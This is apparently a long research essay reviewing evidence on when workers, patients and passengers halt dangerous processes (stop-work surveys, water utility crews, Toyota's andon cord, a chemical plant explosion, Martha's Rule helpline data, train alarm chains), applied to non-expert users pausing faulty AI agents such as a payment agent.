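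Foster and colleagues compared workers' fear of reprisal for 14 actions, including some unrelated to safety, and found that an average of 16% feared it. After they accounted for other differences between workers, fear was greatest among young workers, members of visible minorities, people with a recent injury and people who faced many hazards. They also cite US research by Alexander and Prasad, in which 43% of workers who complained about violations of employment law experienced retaliation and only 15% had their concern addressed.

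Workers who faced the most hazards were also the least likely to know that they could refuse unsafe work. Of those facing seven or more hazards, 69% knew they could refuse and 17% believed they could not, compared with 80% and 5% of those facing one to three.

Even so, among workers who had encountered unsafe work, 63% of those facing seven or more hazards refused it at least once, compared with 40% of those facing three or fewer. A worker who encounters danger every week has many more chances to refuse at least once in a year than one who encounters it every few months, so the difference does not mean that the first group was bolder.

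Barnetson and colleagues argue that a system which waits for workers to complain will direct inspectors away from the workplaces that need them most. A company that relies on its staff to halt faulty agents could likewise overlook the offices where employees are most afraid to do so, if it treats a lack of halts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Surveys since 2020

More recent surveys mostly cover pressure and reporting, so they are a better test of the explanations for silence than of the 39% and 34% rates. Several support the view that managers discourage workers from speaking up.

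Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026) reports on 501 offshore oil and gas workers who answered a union survey in early 2025. A quarter agreed that managers pressured workers not to raise health and safety issues, compared with 16% in a broader survey of Australian workers in 2023. 26% said work did not follow the employer's own safety procedures, compared with 10% in the broader survey. Union members chose whether to take part, so those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

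Its summary also claims that 72% feared for their jobs if they raised safety issues. But that figure comes from injured workers, probably about 38 people, explaining why they had stayed at work when they needed time off.

The campaign group Platform (2023) reports that employers encourage UK offshore workers to report minor issues but reprimand them for raising serious ones that may stop production. The wider study drew on more than 1,000 offshore workers, according to Energy Voice, though Platform was campaigning for changes to the industry. Such reprimands would fall on the cases where stopping work matters most.

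Havtil (2026), the Norwegian offshore regulator, collected answers from 6,349 offshore workers in autumn 2025, a response rate of about 26%. Their ratings were better than in 2023 for pressure not to report injuries and incidents, and for peer pressure that affects safety judgements. The Norwegian-language main report, Havtil's *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet* (2026), includes an index of how free workers feel to speak up, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is worse. Workers who had been through a major reorganisation averaged 2.39, compared with 1.98 for those who had not been through any reorganisation. Reorganisation may not have caused the difference, but a company that reorganises its offices around AI agents has reason to check whether workers feel less free to speak up.

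BehaviorLab's *Always Safe* (2022), a later study of hazard reporting, also quotes workers who felt that nothing happened after they reported unwanted conditions, and others who were too busy to notice or assess dangers. A developer could address the first complaint by showing users the result of each halt, for example that a pause had prevented a duplicate payment.

Construction workers in Massachusetts described a gap between policy and practice much like the one RAD found. *Enhancing Equity and Safety in Construction Workplaces* (2025), by the contractors' association AGC MA, draws on 1,767 survey responses from 2024 and 2025. It found that over 90% of workers said they understood management's commitment to safety, yet a third were taking risks to do their jobs.

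*Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work*, an undated survey by the safety equipment seller TRADESAFE, found that one in four blue-collar workers had seen a near-miss in the past year and not reported it. The share was 51% among those who felt unsafe speaking up, and still 20% among those who felt safe.

### What self-report cannot show

All these figures depend on workers' own judgement of what was unsafe. Barnetson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether refusers were right about the danger. Some refusals may have been false stops, and some workers who carried on may have faced no real danger. A low rate of intervention also does not always mean that workers chose badly, because the threshold rule may favour silence when an unsafe act is trivial and mentioning it will start a quarrel.

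Workers also cannot report hazards they never noticed. More than half of RAD's respondents said they usually failed to realise when their own behaviour was unsafe, and they probably overlooked some of their colleagues' unsafe acts too. If they noticed half of their colleagues' unsafe acts and intervened in 39% of those, they would have intervened in less than 20% of the total. Non-experts overseeing an agent could miss a larger share, because a silent error leaves nothing unusual on the screen.

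The survey results are also uncertain because they depend on respondents' memories and on who was surveyed. Few people count the unsafe acts they see in a week, and some may remember speaking up more readily than staying silent. Companies that agree to take part in a safety survey may also be more careful than most, which could help explain why 97% of RAD's respondents had a stop-work policy. An ethnographer who watched people at work, instead of asking them afterwards, found that they often stopped.

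The surveys also provide little evidence that stops prevent injuries. In Alberta, workers who had refused unsafe work were more likely to report an injury than other workers. Barnetson and colleagues attribute this at least partly to dangerous jobs giving people more reason to refuse. Workers who knew of their right to refuse were less likely to report an injury, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. The poll recorded refusals and injuries over the same 12 months, so it cannot show which came first, or how many more people would have been hurt if nobody had refused.

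## Workplace observation and accident inquiries: how stops are made and suppressed

Repair crews at one water utility stopped work on most days and considered this normal. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes what Jop Havinga saw during three months there studying how safety rules affected everyday work. He had not set out to study stopping. In an interview on The Safety of Work's *How are stop work decisions made?*, he recalled overhearing two fairly new workers discuss which jobs they ought to hand back. He had thought of stopping as a rare, serious decision, but they talked about it as something a good operator has to learn. He later checked his notes to see how often crews stopped and why.

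### Repair crews at a water utility

The findings come mainly from shifts with six crews, ten operators in all, who mend leaks, burst pipes and faulty valves. Some operators work alone with a truck of tools, and others in pairs with an excavator. A dispatch office assigns the jobs. Havinga rode in the passenger seat, watched the work and asked questions between jobs. Havinga and colleagues define a stop-work decision as any case where a crew considers not finishing, or decides not to finish, a job at the assigned time with its usual members.

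Havinga observed that operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. Pairs were about as likely to hand over a job before starting it, but they finished every job they started. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job.

The crews gave practical reasons: another crew had better tools, the job needed more people, or the shift would end too soon. Sometimes a repair would have cut off many homes' water around dinner time. Havinga checked these explanations against site conditions and what other crews did in similar situations. A larger crew or a better tool often makes a job safer as well as easier, but the operators did not think of their choices as safety decisions.

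Havinga saw only one case in which a safety rule on a checklist led a crew to stop. Before leaving the yard, an operator told his colleague that one of their jobs might be on the train lines. Havinga drove with him to the site, where the operator checked the exact location and found that it was inside a rail corridor. He rang dispatch and his supervisor to say that the job needed a rail observer. He had not opened the checklist for work in rail corridors, although Havinga later found the requirement on it.

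Stopping made sense here because the next crew would have an observer and so be safer. Stopping over most checklist items would have brought no such improvement. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to meet. Some ticked the item anyway, some left it blank and some put a cross beside it, but they all did the work in much the same way. Any other crew would have had the same tools and the same problem, so handing over the job would only have delayed it.

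Crews also had to inspect their vehicles before every shift. One operator said a pair would need two hours to do this thoroughly, and crews expected comments from supervisors and dispatch if they took that long. They also said they lacked the skill to judge whether some parts were in good condition. A clerk at the flower-shop chain would be in a similar position if she had to confirm an agent's payment details with no way to check them, and her confirmation would be very little evidence that the details were correct.

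Operators found it easy to stop partly because they did not have to persuade anyone. They told dispatch what the job needed, and dispatch arranged it. They knew that colleagues had stopped because of fatigue without being punished. Dispatchers often expected a handover anyway, because members of the public report faults without knowing what they are looking at, so the first crew sometimes went mainly to find out what the job was.

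Other circumstances made crews more likely to continue. They were reluctant to leave customers without water. They were also reluctant to leave once they had dug a hole, because they would have to either fill it in for the next crew to dig out again or leave it open as a hazard. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they carried on. Operators at the most remote depot, who more often heard what became of the jobs they had handed back, talked most about the extra work that handing back a job made for colleagues.

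This account describes a small group in one organisation in detail, but it does not establish how many injuries the handovers prevented. Havinga said in the interview that sharing the planning among dispatchers, supervisors and operators probably also made stopping easier than it would be for a worker who gets each job directly from one boss.

### Focus groups in the gas industry

Workers who handle liquefied petroleum gas described stopping as harder. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with people in various roles in that industry. They concluded that whether someone stops work depends on the circumstances as well as on that person's willingness.

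According to Havinga and colleagues' summary of those discussions, workers found it harder to stop a task when they feared how others would respond, disagreed about how risky it was, or worried about whether they would seem credible. Their experience and job security also made a difference. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier, as did written procedures and stop-work policies, which a worker could give as the reason. The clerk might likewise find it easier to say that company rules require a pause for every new bank account than that she distrusts this particular payment.

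Having to justify a stop can put people off making one. David Provan, who worked on the gas study and conducted the interview on The Safety of Work, said that having to explain the decision to a supervisor or ring a call centre was one more barrier. Havinga had also noticed that it helps when workers don't have to explain themselves. He pointed out that this does not fit neatly with the usual advice that safe workplaces need open discussion. He also said that people often find it hard to put their reasons into words. Non-experts are likely to find this harder, because they may notice that an agent is behaving oddly without being able to name the fault.

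### Different things counted as a stop

The water crews' readiness to stop also seems to conflict with the surveys, in which employees intervened in 39% of the unsafe acts they saw and Alberta workers refused dangerous work about a third of the time. Much of this conflict comes from different ways of counting. The surveys measured how often workers acted on dangers they had recognised, whereas Havinga looked through jobs for any that a crew did not finish as planned.

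Suppose a crew has ten jobs in a week. It hands over four because it lacks the right tools, and it keeps working through the one situation it considers dangerous. Havinga's method would show stops on 40% of jobs, while a survey about unsafe work would show a stop rate of 0%. Both figures would be correct. The survey would also miss any handover that made the work safer if the crew remembered it only as a tool problem.

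The gas study used a third approach, asking workers to discuss stopping for safety. Such discussions probably bring out the difficult cases, since people have little reason to remember a routine handover. Provan noted that his team never watched anyone make the decision. Havinga expects every organisation to have both difficult and routine decisions. His study therefore does not show that the surveyed workers were wrong to describe stopping as risky or unpleasant.

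The water crews' handovers also differed from the Alberta cases in which a supervisor gave a refused task to someone else, because the crews told dispatch what the next crew would need.

### The andon cord, step by step

Car factories have built a stop into routine work by combining it with a call for help. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) and Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) describe how Toyota's andon cord works on a moving assembly line:

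1. A worker notices a problem, such as a seat belt that will not fasten properly, and pulls the cord.
2. A lamp on a signboard shows which station needs help.
3. The line keeps moving towards the next fixed position, which is the end of one complete work cycle.
4. The team leader goes to the station and helps the worker correct or contain the problem.
5. If they solve it in time, the line does not stop. Otherwise it halts at the fixed position.
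6. The team looks for the cause, so that the problem does not simply return after the restart.

The delay between the pull and the stop is perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, as cited by Lean Blog (2026). At NUMMI, a Californian plant that Toyota ran as a joint venture with General Motors, the team had 60 seconds, according to *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997). According to Toyota's booklet, the delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the work sites in step when the line halts.

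The short window for help also makes frequent pulls affordable. Helper and Henderson (2016) report that stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. If each of the roughly 2,000 weekly pulls at Toyota's Kentucky plant stopped production for one minute, the plant would lose about 33 hours a week. With the window, a worker can raise a doubt that may turn out to be nothing, and the company usually loses only a little of a team leader's time.

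The default also matters. Under the fixed-position system, the line stops without further action by the worker if nobody solves the problem. Helper and Henderson describe a different version, in which the first pull summons help and the worker must pull again to stop the line. The worker then has to insist, possibly in front of a team leader who would prefer to carry on. Similarly, when a clerk reports a suspicious payment, an AI agent could stop unless someone clears the payment, or continue unless she objects again.

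*The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report by Schifferes (2007), gives the figure of 2,000 pulls a week but does not explain how they were counted. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites 5,000 a day from the Kentucky plant's virtual tour, which would be 25,000 in a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC figure. The sources may cover different years or count different things, and neither is a research study, so the true rate is uncertain. Even at the lower figure, pulling the cord was an ordinary event.

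Toyota's managers were not sure that American workers would use the cord responsibly. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, told Adler and colleagues that there had been heavy arguments about installing it: "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest." Nearly all of the first production workers came from the General Motors plant that had previously occupied the site, and traditional General Motors plants did not let workers stop the line. *Teams at NUMMI* (Adler, 1996) reports that by 1986 the largely unchanged workforce was almost twice as productive as the old plant's had been in its best years, and that quality was the highest in the industry.

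Those results would be unlikely if abuse of the cord had been widespread. The results do not show how much the cord itself contributed, because Toyota also changed training, job security and how work was organised.

NUMMI's managers could also undo a stop. Adler found that, under production pressure, group leaders sometimes pulled the cord again immediately to keep the line going and put off dealing with the underlying problem. Workers could still signal a problem, but someone more senior decided whether the line stopped for it.

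### When nobody answers the cord

Schifferes blames the two pulls a week at Ford's Dearborn truck plant on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), which Mark Graban later updated, adds an account from Liker, who has studied Toyota for decades.

Liker told Graban that Ford had made a serious effort. It worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and it created team leaders who stayed off the line so that they could respond to pulls. Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with the Kentucky Truck plant, which built the same trucks without such team leaders. The department warned that it would eliminate the role unless Dearborn's output and quality proved its value. Ford eventually dropped the role.

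Liker thinks the old seniority system and the history of poor relations also played a part. He believes the approach would have worked with more time, but says he cannot prove it. His account is second-hand, and it leaves unclear whether the team leaders were still in place when the BBC's figure of two pulls a week was recorded. It still suggests that mistrust alone may be too simple an explanation, since a worker has little reason to pull a cord if no one is free to help.

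A pull can go unanswered even where workers are used to pulling the cord. The Lean Enterprise Institute describes an evening at NUMMI when a worker named Anna could not complete a job within the 90 seconds allowed and pulled the cord. Nobody came, because injuries, holidays and other absences had left every team leader and the group leader filling in on the line. The line stopped, and Anna had to finish the job and restart the line herself. NUMMI had built some of this risk into its staffing. Adler reports that team leaders were supposed to spend about 40% of their time filling in for others.

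A user of an agent can end up in Anna's position. If the clerk pauses an invoice run and the only person who can check it is away, she must either leave the suppliers unpaid or restart the agent without knowing whether she was right to pause it.

### An operator who did not shut down the plant

The consequences are more serious in a chemical plant. H2tools (2025), a hydrogen safety website, presents a case from a 2018 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. Written procedures at a high-risk facility let operators on duty start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. The training materials included this rule explicitly, and operators confirmed in interviews that they had received the training and understood the rule.

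A chemical reaction began to run away, and the pressure and temperature rose rapidly. The control room operator did not start the shutdown. The plant released a large amount of flammable material, which formed a vapour cloud and exploded, injuring people and causing major damage.

The operator told investigators that he had not felt comfortable using his authority to shut down the process and that a supervisor should have been there to make the decision. When they asked why, he said that investigators had often second-guessed such shutdowns. Earlier reports supported his account. They described how operators could have controlled the process while keeping it running, and some suggested disciplinary action, although the company never took any.

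In this case the operator had a working control and knew he had the authority to use it, but he lacked confidence that others would accept his decision. The earlier investigators may have been right that gentler measures would have worked, but they had time to look for them. Suppose one in ten such surges would end in an explosion. An operator who shut the plant down every time would prevent it, and investigators could then find a gentler alternative by studying the other nine shutdowns. If they record those nine as mistakes, operators will learn to wait before shutting down.

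The book does not name the plant, so outsiders cannot compare its account with an official accident report. The explanation also comes from an operator who had reason to defend himself after an explosion. But the earlier investigation reports do not depend on his memory, and they contain the criticism he described.

### Schedule pressure, unclear signals and rank

Managers can suppress stops without forbidding them. Graban recalls a machining worker at a General Motors engine plant in the mid-1990s who wanted to stop the line for quality checks, "but management says to keep the line running." In 2026 he read about sixty online reviews by Ford workers and found similar language. He acknowledges that anonymous reviews cannot show how the plants operate, and people who post them may be unusually dissatisfied.

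A plant that avoids short stops may need a longer one later. According to Lean Blog, Carlos Tavares, then head of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts in 2024 that a bad enough backlog of faulty vehicles means stopping the main plant to clear it. A worker who pulls a cord to stop the line causes a delay that others can see and trace to a station, while the later repairs come out of someone else's budget. Colleagues may also resent the delay. An expert interviewed by Safety+Health said that some workers hold back because they know another department will have to speed up to compensate.

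This pressure is harder to resist when it is unclear what warrants a stop. Helper and Henderson point out that Toyota could not specify in advance exactly when a worker should pull the cord. An assembly plant may have more than 500 work stations, each with its own tasks and possible faults. Managers therefore had to trust workers' judgement, and workers had to trust that managers would accept a reasonable pull even if it proved unnecessary. The water utility had detailed checklists, but crews disagreed about what counted as "machinery" and who was an "authorised person".

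People who know less sometimes stop when they are unsure. A speaker at a National Academies workshop on offshore safety said that today's workers lack confidence in their technical knowledge, so they tend to stop and call the office when they see a problem. He meant this as a criticism of their training, and it is only one person's impression. For safety, though, stopping to ask is a sensible response to uncertainty, provided someone answers. The operator in the chemical plant was also unsure, but he had no supervisor beside him and let the process continue.

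Rank discourages stops in two ways. A worker may not want to contradict a supervisor, a reason also given to Safety+Health, or may think the decision is the supervisor's. The chemical operator seems to have thought the decision was his supervisor's, despite a written rule to the contrary. Reminding him of his authority would probably not have changed his mind.

### Assertiveness training

Companies often respond by training workers to speak up. The best-known model is crew resource management, which airlines use to teach cockpit crews to communicate and work together. Early versions heavily emphasized assertiveness, so that a junior pilot would challenge a captain who was making a mistake.

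Havinga and colleagues cite research in which some of these programmes made people more willing to challenge superiors during training exercises. They also cite two reviews to support the claim that crew resource management as a whole has not been found to improve safety in aviation or elsewhere. Whether people speak up also depends on who is listening, the atmosphere in the group and the organisation's policies, and a course for individual workers can do little to change these.

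This research shows that a change in behaviour during an exercise is not good evidence of fewer accidents, but it does not establish that assertiveness training fails. Crew resource management teaches several skills at once, so its overall record does not isolate the effect of assertiveness. Serious accidents are also rare in aviation, so a modest improvement is hard to detect.

Havinga and colleagues question whether workers need special training or stop-work policies when stopping is already routine. They recommend giving crews another way to get the job done, such as a specialist team that takes over when a particular hazard appears. But the gas workers found it useful to have a rule to point to, which is a reason to keep written policies. A policy may matter much more at a site where a worker has to defend a handover than at a utility where nobody questions one.

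Assertiveness also helps only when there is somebody to stand up to. It might help a junior pilot with an overconfident captain, but the chemical operator was worried about investigators who would arrive weeks later, and Anna needed a colleague who was free to help. The florist does not need courage to interrupt software, but the clerk may need some when her manager wants to restart the agent before anyone has checked the payment.

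## Public records: hospital helplines, passenger alarms and robotaxi stop buttons

Patients and their relatives usually know much less medicine than ward staff, but under a scheme called Martha's Rule, hospitals in England now let them call in another clinical team if they think the staff are missing something. Hospitals record each call and what the other team found, so the figures include an expert's judgement of whether the alarm was justified, which the worker surveys lacked.

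### How Martha's Rule began

Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bike in 2021 and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in hospital and died after staff did not act on her family's concerns that she was getting worse. In 2022 a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. The BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* describes the campaign her parents then led for a way to get an urgent review.

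NHS England announced 143 pilot sites for Martha's Rule in May 2024 and extended the scheme to all other acute hospitals in 2025. Hospital trusts have until 31 March 2027 to put it fully in place for inpatients, according to NHS England's public guide, *Martha's Rule*. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care announced its extension to all maternity services (*Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026). Emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

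### What happens when someone calls

The scheme works in steps:

1. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.
2. A patient or relative who is worried speaks to the ward team.
3. If the team does not deal with the concern, the patient or relative rings the hospital's Martha's Rule number. Staff who feel that colleagues are ignoring their concerns can ring it too.
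4. The caller answers a few questions. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust asks who the caller is worried about, what worries them most, and whether other staff on the ward can help in the meantime.
5. A clinician from another team, often a critical care outreach nurse, reviews the patient or finds someone who can.
6. The reviewer tells the caller what they found and what will happen next.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule* core standards require a reviewer who is not directly responsible for the patient's ongoing care. This matters because the ward team has already formed a view and may have dismissed the family's concern because of it. Similarly, a clerk who distrusts an agent's payment would get a more useful check from someone in accounts than from the office that bought the agent.

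A call escalates the patient's case, but treatment continues while the reviewer comes, so a needless call mostly takes up clinicians' time. Callers only have to say that the patient seems to be getting worse and that nobody is responding, without naming a disease or proposing a treatment.

The helpline has a narrow purpose. Royal United Hospitals Bath sends requests for a general medical update or a second opinion on a diagnosis back to the ward's staff and managers.

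### The official figures

NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports 12,301 calls between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 4,047 helped to identify acute deterioration (a rapid worsening of the patient's health), and 2,310 of those led to changes in treatment, including 524 transfers to a higher level of care.

The announcement's figure of 2,310 patients comes from data that count calls, and one patient may account for several. By May 2026 the totals had risen to 16,160 calls, 2,965 changes in treatment and 664 transfers. Healthcare Today reports more than 19,000 calls by the end of July, including a record 1,678 that month.

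Successive releases also show what happened as more people used the line. The first row below takes its call count from NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) and its outcomes from South West Londoner's *Martha’s Rule sees necessary changes to patients’ care growing since rollout*. The December row comes from NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026).

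| From September 2024 to | Calls | Acute deterioration | Treatment changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5,583 | 2,277 (41%) | 1,058 (19%) |
| December 2025 | 10,119 | 3,457 (34%) | 1,885 (19%) |
| February 2026 | 12,301 | 4,047 (33%) | 2,310 (19%) |
| May 2026 | 16,160 | 4,986 (31%) | 2,965 (18%) |

The number of calls almost tripled, while the share that changed a patient's treatment hardly moved. The share about acute deterioration fell by a quarter, which fits some doctors' fear that many calls would be needless. But if most of the new calls had been needless, the share that changed treatment should have fallen too.

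The comparison is rough. NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one release with another. Hospitals correct their returns, although this raised the total for the first eleven months by only about 1%. A bigger problem is that NHS England gave hospitals a longer list of outcomes to choose from in June 2025, which may have led them to record more changes in treatment.

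### Families, patients and staff

The most detailed tables are in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), which separates the calls by who made them:

| Caller | Calls | Acute deterioration | Share of that caller's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Calls from staff were roughly twice as likely to identify acute deterioration as calls from patients and families. For each call that identified it, patients and families made 2.6 that did not, while staff made 0.7. Training evidently helps people tell a dangerous change from a worrying but harmless one.

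Lay callers still made 3,183 of the 4,336 calls (73%) that identified acute deterioration, because there were so many more of them. A hospital that restricted the line to staff would have had a much better hit rate but would have lost those 3,183 calls. When a review takes a nurse little time and the patient's life may be at stake, calling makes sense even if the chance of being right is far below 28%.

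Skill doesn't fully explain the gap. Staff have ordinary ways to get help for a patient and are supposed to use this line only when those have failed, so the cases they call about are probably serious and disputed. They also know what counts as acute deterioration, whereas relatives may ring about any problem that nobody will deal with. Patients who are deteriorating fastest may be too ill to phone, which could help explain why patients' own calls have the lowest rate.

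Staff made 1,937 calls because they felt that nobody was responding, even though they had training, access to the notes and colleagues they could ask. Martha's parents see the calls as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect care every day. The calls don't show why colleagues failed to respond, so staff shortages could explain some of them. But they fit the evidence from factories and chemical plants that knowing about a danger is often not enough to get it dealt with.

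### What counts as a justified call

The remaining 9,145 calls were not simply mistakes. In 3,340 of them the reviewer found another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication. Another 3,360 concerned poor communication, including about plans for discharge. Only 1,014, or 11%, were about something non-clinical. The proportion of callers who were "right" therefore depends heavily on the definition:

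| Definition of a justified call | Calls to March 2026 | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Acute deterioration, and the patient moved to higher or specialist care | 574 | 4% |
| Acute deterioration, and any change in treatment | 2,504 | 19% |
| Acute deterioration | 4,336 | 32% |
| Acute deterioration or another clinical concern | 7,676 | 57% |

The narrowest definition is too strict, since a patient who needed antibiotics and got them had good reason to call, but the broadest may be too generous for an emergency line. Even among calls about acute deterioration, 42% ended with documented advice and no further change to the patient's care. Some of those callers may have reported a real decline that the ward was already treating correctly.

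Anyone who counts false stops of AI agents will face the same choice between judging a stop by the user's stated reason and judging it by whether it was useful. If the florist pauses her agent because she suspects fraud and finds that it has paid a supplier twice by mistake, her suspicion was wrong but the pause was useful. A log that records only whether her stated reason was correct would count the pause as an error.

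### Dangers that the monitoring missed

Nurses regularly measure a patient's heart rate, temperature and other signs and combine them into an early warning score. A high score triggers a review. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review.

In 14% of these cases the patient went on to higher or specialist care, and in another 55% treatment changed in some other way. Together, these made up 1,248 calls in ten months in which somebody noticed a problem that needed action and the standard measurements had not set off an alarm. Relatives know how the patient normally talks, eats and behaves, and these can change before heart rate does.

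NHS England urges caution with these figures, which hospitals collect to manage the scheme, not to compare methods of detection. The figures include calls from staff as well as lay people. A low score does not prove the ward would have missed the problem, because a doctor might have noticed it on the next round.

The closest parallel in an AI agent's work is a silent error, which passes every check the user can see. A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may sense that an invoice is odd even though the software has marked it as valid. The hospital figures are a reason to take such doubts seriously, though a relative has known the patient for years and a new user may not be familiar with the agent's work.

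Asking patients the daily question also seems to prompt useful calls. Staff had asked it in 1,854 of the acute deterioration cases, and the answer prompted the call in 448. About 80% of those 448 calls led to a change in care, compared with 71% of calls with another cause. The groups may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that some people, when asked, will report a worry they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

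### Missed cases and lives saved

The tables cover only cases in which someone called, so these percentages don't show how many patients got worse without anyone calling.

The share of calls that were right would be 32% whether callers caught most of the deteriorating patients or only a few. Suppose each of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration concerned a different patient. Callers would have caught 87% of the patients who needed such a call if there were 5,000 of them in these hospitals, but only 9% if there were 50,000. A hospital could even raise the share of right calls by making the helpline number harder to find, because only the most certain callers would persist, while more patients would deteriorate without anyone calling.

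The number of lives saved is uncertain because the figures include no comparison group. NHS England describes transfers to higher care as "potentially life-saving" and says early evidence suggests the scheme is saving lives, which is plausible given what happened to Martha Mills. But some of the patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call, and that delay might have been decisive for only some of them.

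*National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, a study description from England's health research funder, NIHR, leaves open whether Martha's Rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients. The large follow-up study it describes began in July 2026 and is due to last three years.

### Who knows about the scheme

People can't use a right they have never heard of, and in a September 2025 survey of 2,047 members of the public, 32% were aware of Martha's Rule. Of those, 83% had heard about it through the news. People with a higher education were four times as likely to know about it, and awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups.

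The NIHR Policy Research Unit's *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026) introduces the interim evaluation that included the survey. The researchers also studied three hospital trusts in depth and reviewed earlier evidence. Patients, families and staff told them that the scheme amplified their voices. The researchers found barriers for several groups, including isolated people, older adults, young people without a guardian, and people with disabilities, poor literacy or difficulty with the language. They also found that hospitals used the daily question inconsistently and needed to tell patients more clearly what resulted from a call.

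Poor feedback may discourage people from calling again. A caller who never learns that the reviewer ordered a scan has little reason to think that calling helped. In the RAD survey, one in five employees said that when they didn't intervene, it was usually because they thought it would do no good.

The call data do not entirely match these concerns about access. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of the acute deterioration calls but only 21.3% of hospital care, while those from the least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5% of calls and 18.2% of care. Posters on the ward may reach people the news did not. Patients from poorer areas may also be sicker or get less attention, in which case they would need the line more and could still be underusing it. The figures include calls from staff, so they don't directly measure how confident poorer families feel about ringing.

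### The feared flood of calls

Many hospital staff expected helplines to cause problems. Chris Subbe, writing for the Royal College of Physicians, described the worry that relatives would call critical care teams over trivial matters, "down to complaints about the quality of the tea". On a Patient Safety Learning forum, a member planning a similar helpline said colleagues feared it would add complaints and unnecessary referrals to an already busy service. Another member expected about one patient a month and wanted evidence to reassure doubtful colleagues.

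Older schemes were somewhat reassuring. A Pittsburgh hospital introduced Condition H, for "help", in 2005, after the mother of Josie King, a toddler who had died in another American hospital, campaigned to let families call a rapid response team themselves. Ryan's Rule, in the Australian state of Queensland, is named after Ryan Saunders, a small boy who died in 2007 of an infection that doctors had not diagnosed. Families are meant to speak first to a nurse or doctor, then to the nurse in charge, and finally to ring a statewide number for a clinical review. England had its own forerunner in Reading, a helpline called Call 4 Concern. In *Patients inspired me to create a new service*, Odell (2024) recalls how she came to set it up.

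Subbe points out that such services have operated across most of Australia and New Zealand for some time, and that published data show very few patients and families use them. He considers this both fortunate and unfortunate, because low use spares the outreach team but may also mean that people in need are not calling.

The English line has also received fairly few calls. It took 1,180 in March 2026, or five to six for each hospital site that reported. The health service has about 1.5 million admissions a month, so that is about one call for every 1,300 admissions. Seven trusts tested the scheme in their emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026. They received 69 calls in total and needed no extra clinical staff. Merope Mills said in early 2026 that people were not overusing the process.

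In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (September 2026), an anonymous critical care outreach nurse writes that their hospital had run a similar line for six years and typically received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real worries about a patient. As Martha's Rule became better known, more people rang about complaints, waiting times and other matters outside its purpose. The nurse supports the scheme but wants clearer explanations of what it is for, somewhere else to send other concerns, and support for staff who take difficult calls.

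This is one hospital, and the national share of non-clinical calls is low, but a national average can hide a heavy burden on a few teams. The Intensive Care Society and two nursing and outreach groups welcomed Martha's Rule but said it would need proper resources to work. The nurse's request for another route seems a better remedy than discouraging calls. A relative angry about a delayed scan may be ringing the emergency line only because there is no other number that anyone answers.

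### Alarm chains and emergency brakes

Train passengers can often stop the train themselves, whereas hospital callers can only summon help. On Indian Railways, pulling the alarm chain releases air from the brake pipe, which starts to apply the brakes. Because passengers don't have to persuade anyone first, they can act quickly if somebody is trapped in a door, but they can also misuse the chain to wait for a late friend or get off near home.

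Such misuse differs from a false stop by a worried relative. The passenger knows that nothing is wrong and gains from a stop that delays everyone else on the train, and perhaps people on the trains behind it. India's Railways Act of 1989 therefore makes it an offence to use the alarm "without reasonable and sufficient cause", punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. The wording leaves room for an honest mistake. But a frightened passenger has only seconds to decide and may not know how an official will later judge the reason, so a harsher penalty could deter some of the pulls that the railway wants.

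A false stop can also be dangerous. In January 2025, passengers on the Pushpak Express in Maharashtra wrongly believed that their train was on fire. Somebody pulled the alarm chain, and people climbed down onto the neighbouring track, where another express hit them and killed at least 12. The stop had left frightened people beside a live railway line with nobody directing them.

Missed stops can be worse than unnecessary ones. In June 1998 a wheel on a German high-speed train broke near Eschede, and a piece of metal came up through the floor of a carriage. A passenger who saw it had an emergency brake within reach but went to look for a conductor instead. The conductor wanted to inspect the damage before stopping the train, as company rules required. The train derailed before anyone stopped it, and 101 people died.

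Railways have tried to reduce needless stops without removing the alarm. A cover or seal over the handle prevents accidental pulls and makes deliberate ones more conspicuous, but it delays the alarm by a second or two. It does little to deter someone determined to get off the train.

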